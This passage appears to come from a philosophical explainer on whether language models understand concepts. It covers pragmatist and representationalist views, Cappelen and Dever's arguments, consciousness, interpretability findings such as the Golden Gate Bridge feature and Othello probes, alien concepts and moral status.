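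Pragmatists ask what we gain by attributing understanding to a model. Van Dijk argues that talk of what a model "knows" or "confuses" can help people phrase requests, explain mistakes and judge how far to rely on an answer. Engineers landing a rover on Mars, by contrast, do better with physics than with talk of what the rover wants. Scientists may also have good reasons to avoid mental terms for language models, for instance if these terms fit badly with what neuroscientists say about mental states.

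The difficulty for pragmatists is that an attribution can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. Saying that a model "understands recipes" may be accurate enough for someone planning dinner, but relying on it could be dangerous for someone with a nut allergy. If crediting a model with the concept of red keeps giving correct predictions in new cases, a representationalist would try to explain why by looking for a state in the model that functions as that concept. A pragmatist may welcome that research but deny that we need its results before making the attribution.

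These theories often agree about particular cases. For example, a model might define a haiku correctly and then repeatedly accept poems with the wrong number of syllables. Attributing the ordinary concept of a haiku to this model would explain its behaviour poorly. Its inconsistent answers also give us little reason to expect a single state behind them, and the attribution would mislead anyone who wanted help with a poem.

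### From answering questions to having a mind

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further than any of this in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They begin by observing that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that such abilities belong to a network, so a system that really answers questions and makes suggestions must also have beliefs, desires and the rest of the network. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

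They also warn against inferring from a system's mistakes that it has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and cry over things an imaginary friend told them, and nobody doubts that they have minds. The warning is fair about minds in general, but mistakes can still be evidence that a system lacks a particular concept. A child who calls every four-legged animal a dog has a mind but does not yet have our concept of a dog.

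Cappelen and Dever's opponents will object to the opening observation because Block's machine would also answer "Paris", and someone who had not seen its lookup table would say that it had understood. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who say "ChatGPT understands questions" are neither speaking loosely nor pretending. They may well be right, but people can mean something literally and still be mistaken, as Clever Hans's admirers were.

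Answering questions is also uncertain evidence of a whole mind. Healthy adults who can answer questions also have beliefs and want things, but abilities that usually occur together don't always do so. Some people with aphasia can still play chess despite their impaired language, and language models have correctly defined concepts that they then failed to use correctly. So I think Ana should look for evidence of each ability rather than infer them all from one.

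### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Some philosophers and scientists think none of this evidence could justify attributing understanding to a system that lacks consciousness. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that, in the ordinary use of the words, intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires awareness. Searle also came to connect understanding with consciousness.

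*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) defends the opposite view. It distinguishes the structure of meaning, which includes how concepts relate and how context changes them, from the conscious experience of meaning. It holds that a system understands if it responds to that structure, whether or not it experiences anything. On this view, Searle's original room did not understand Chinese because its rule book was too primitive to model how meanings are related, but language models do model those relations.

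One of their examples comes from mathematics. When Évariste Galois and others introduced the idea of a group, groups had many properties that no mathematician had yet thought of. Meaning can therefore have a structure that nobody is conscious of. But the example does not show that anything can understand that structure unconsciously, since nobody understood those properties until mathematicians worked them out.

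Some researchers argue that mathematics borrowed from quantum theory describes how both people and models combine concepts. If so, this would be further evidence of a similarity in structure. Penrose could accept that similarity and still say that only people understand.

The disagreement is partly about the word "understand". People say that someone who understands has a feeling of things making sense, but they also stop saying that a student understands if he has the feeling and then gets every exercise wrong. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a system understands if it gets the exercises right but feels nothing. Ana can avoid some of the confusion by saying which abilities she has found and leaving open whether any experience accompanies them.

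### What interpretability adds

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a network do. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use findings from this field to distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first level, a system connects different appearances of one thing. At the second, it connects facts about the world, and at the third, it connects many facts under one principle.

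**Conceptual understanding.** At this level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic studied "features" in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, which are directions in the model's vector space. One feature became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages or contained a picture of it. The feature was most active only for that bridge, so it didn't simply represent bridges or San Francisco. When the researchers fixed the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

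This last result shows that the feature can drive what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the feature, because the feature never reaches such a level in normal use. A 2025 study found a feature for eyes that was active for the word for "eyes" in several languages, for the colon in ":)" and for computer code that draws eyes.

A model has **state-of-the-world understanding** when it connects its concepts into facts and tracks what changes. The network that learned Othello from lists of moves is a small example. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers trained a simple detector, called a probe, to tell from the network's internal states whether each square was black, white or blank. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, although the pieces change colour throughout the game. The researchers could also change which moves the network predicted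 by altering its internal representation of the board.

**Principled understanding.** A model reaches this level when it finds a rule that connects many facts, so that it no longer has to memorise each one. Some small networks suddenly begin to get new examples right after a long period of training in which they were correct only on examples they had already seen. Researchers call this change "grokking". The network that developed its own method for adding hours on a clock changed in this way, from something like Block's table to a general method. Testing it only on sums from its training data would not have revealed the difference.

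The Othello and clock networks were small and had one task each, so they show what training can produce but not what happens inside a large chatbot. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that better mechanisms do not replace cruder ones, so a single model may use a general method for one question and a memorised phrase for the next. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism does a particular job rather than whether language models understand.

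### Why the findings need behaviour

A researcher who finds a pattern inside a model still has to work out what it represents. Suppose Ana finds an internal state that is active whenever she shows the model a ripe tomato, a strawberry or a cherry. The state might equally represent red or ripe fruit. To find out which, she has to show the model a red bus and a green strawberry, and see how its answers change when engineers alter the state.

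Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this problem is general. Researchers tend to look for the concepts they already have. In the Othello research, the results were very different when researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours", depending on whose turn it was, instead of black and white. The network apparently classified the squares from the point of view of the player about to move, which the researchers had not expected.

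The search for beliefs is another example. Friedman and Duede describe a recent account on which a state counts as a belief only if states of that kind are mostly accurate, fit together, occur across many topics and guide what the system does. Researchers have trained probes to tell from a model's internal states whether a sentence such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" is true. Some early probes failed on sentences containing "not", so they were not detecting truth in general. Later probes did better. But even a successful probe might be detecting what experts widely believe, which nearly always matches the truth in the examples used.

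Researchers also have trouble using probes to separate belief from what philosophers call acceptance, which is treating something as true for a practical purpose. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is honest without believing it. Her reasoning in court would look the same either way, so we would learn more by seeing whether she lends him money. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers similarly need to vary a model's evidence and the stakes, and watch what it does in each setting.

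Their argument still leaves a need for interpretability because, as Block showed, a system could pass a behavioural test by looking up stored answers. Behavioural and internal evidence can correct each other. An engineer inspecting a model may find that it looked up its perfect answers, and a tester may find that an internal state thought to represent "red" fails to track the colour of buses.

### Attribution by degree and by concept

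A person can have a concept only in part. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi cite the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who thinks that understanding comes in degrees and is a matter of having a rich network of connections. One person may know that an elm is a tree, another may be able to recognise one in winter, and a third may know which diseases kill it. All three can use the word "elm", but some understand it better than others.

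Ana should distinguish how much a model understands from how confident she is about it. In the earlier example, a pass on an easy test raised her estimate of the probability that a model had a concept to 66%. That figure measures her confidence that the model has the concept, not how much of the concept it has. She might be almost certain that a model understands a word only slightly, or unsure whether it understands the word thoroughly or not at all.

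As with Ben's brown tomato, which cases a system gets wrong and whether it corrects itself matter more than how many it gets wrong. Getting 70% of questions right does not mean understanding 70% of a concept.

We should also attribute understanding one concept, or at least one family of concepts, at a time. A single verdict on whether the 2023 version of GPT-4 "understands" would have hidden how much better it did on colours than on bodily movement. Ana can instead say that a model reliably applies "red" to photographs and reasons well about unusual red things, but that she has little evidence about "itch". This is also more useful to someone who wants to use the model to sort tomatoes.

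### Concepts that are coherent but unlike ours

A model that disagrees with people about a word may be confused, or it may be consistently using a different concept. To explore the second possibility, Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people have begun to die younger. Researchers give a machine medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and it identifies a crucial factor. Its examples of the factor are some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may be real and important even though no human word or description picks it out.

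A machine might express an alien concept in familiar words. A program that prints "Lucie is high risk" need not mean what a bank manager would mean by it. Fluent English is therefore poor evidence that a machine's concepts are not alien.

The tests for a single concept can help Ana tell whether a model has an alien concept or is confused. If it sorts tomatoes into "red" and "not red" in a way that puzzles her, but draws the same boundary from one task to the next, it is probably using some concept. Colour-blind people are a mild example, since their colour judgements were orderly but followed a different order.

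Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with a concept that has no translation. One is to find something in our own language that corresponds closely enough for the purpose. They compare this to treating "ouch" as if it meant "I am in pain". "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, but a listener who confuses them will still know whom to help. The other is to learn the new concept. If the way the model sorted tomatoes into two crates turned out to predict which ones would rot by Friday, Ana could study the crates, invent a word and learn to use it.

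Such a model would not share Ana's concept of red, whatever word it used, but it would be odd to say that it understood nothing about tomatoes. Testing whether a system shares our concepts helps us find out whether we and the system can understand each other. A system could fail that test because it has detected something we have not.

### Why shared concepts do not settle moral status

Something has moral status if how we treat it matters for its own sake. Many people think this depends on whether it is conscious, and in particular on whether it can suffer.

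Ana's tests were not designed to find out whether a system experiences anything. They rely on relations, behaviour and mechanism because people can establish a shared meaning without comparing experiences. A system could therefore pass them without experiencing anything, unless passing turns out to require experience. Even sharing the concept of pain is different from feeling pain. People born unable to feel pain can still learn what the word refers to and tell when others are hurt. A newborn can feel pain but has no concept of it that she could share, and it matters a great deal whether she is hurt.

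If understanding requires consciousness, as Penrose argues, then a model cannot be more likely to understand than to be conscious. Someone who accepts this and thinks a conscious model is very unlikely should be at least as doubtful that the model understands, and will want much more evidence than correct answers about limes. Someone who thinks understanding is possible without consciousness can accept those answers as evidence of understanding without concluding anything about experience.

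Whether a system can be harmed may depend on more than consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein note that on one important account, it depends on whether the system's desires are satisfied, though they allow that full consciousness may be needed as well. Even on that account, shared concepts would not be enough, because a system could know exactly what red is and have no preferences. Ana would also need evidence that it had desires, such as goals it kept pursuing when the wording and circumstances changed.

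Shared concepts do matter when a system talks about itself. A model's statement that it is in pain can be a report of pain only if the model uses "pain" to mean roughly what we do. Ana could check that with her tests. She would then need to find out whether the statement depended on anything in the model that could plausibly be pain, or only on how people write about pain.
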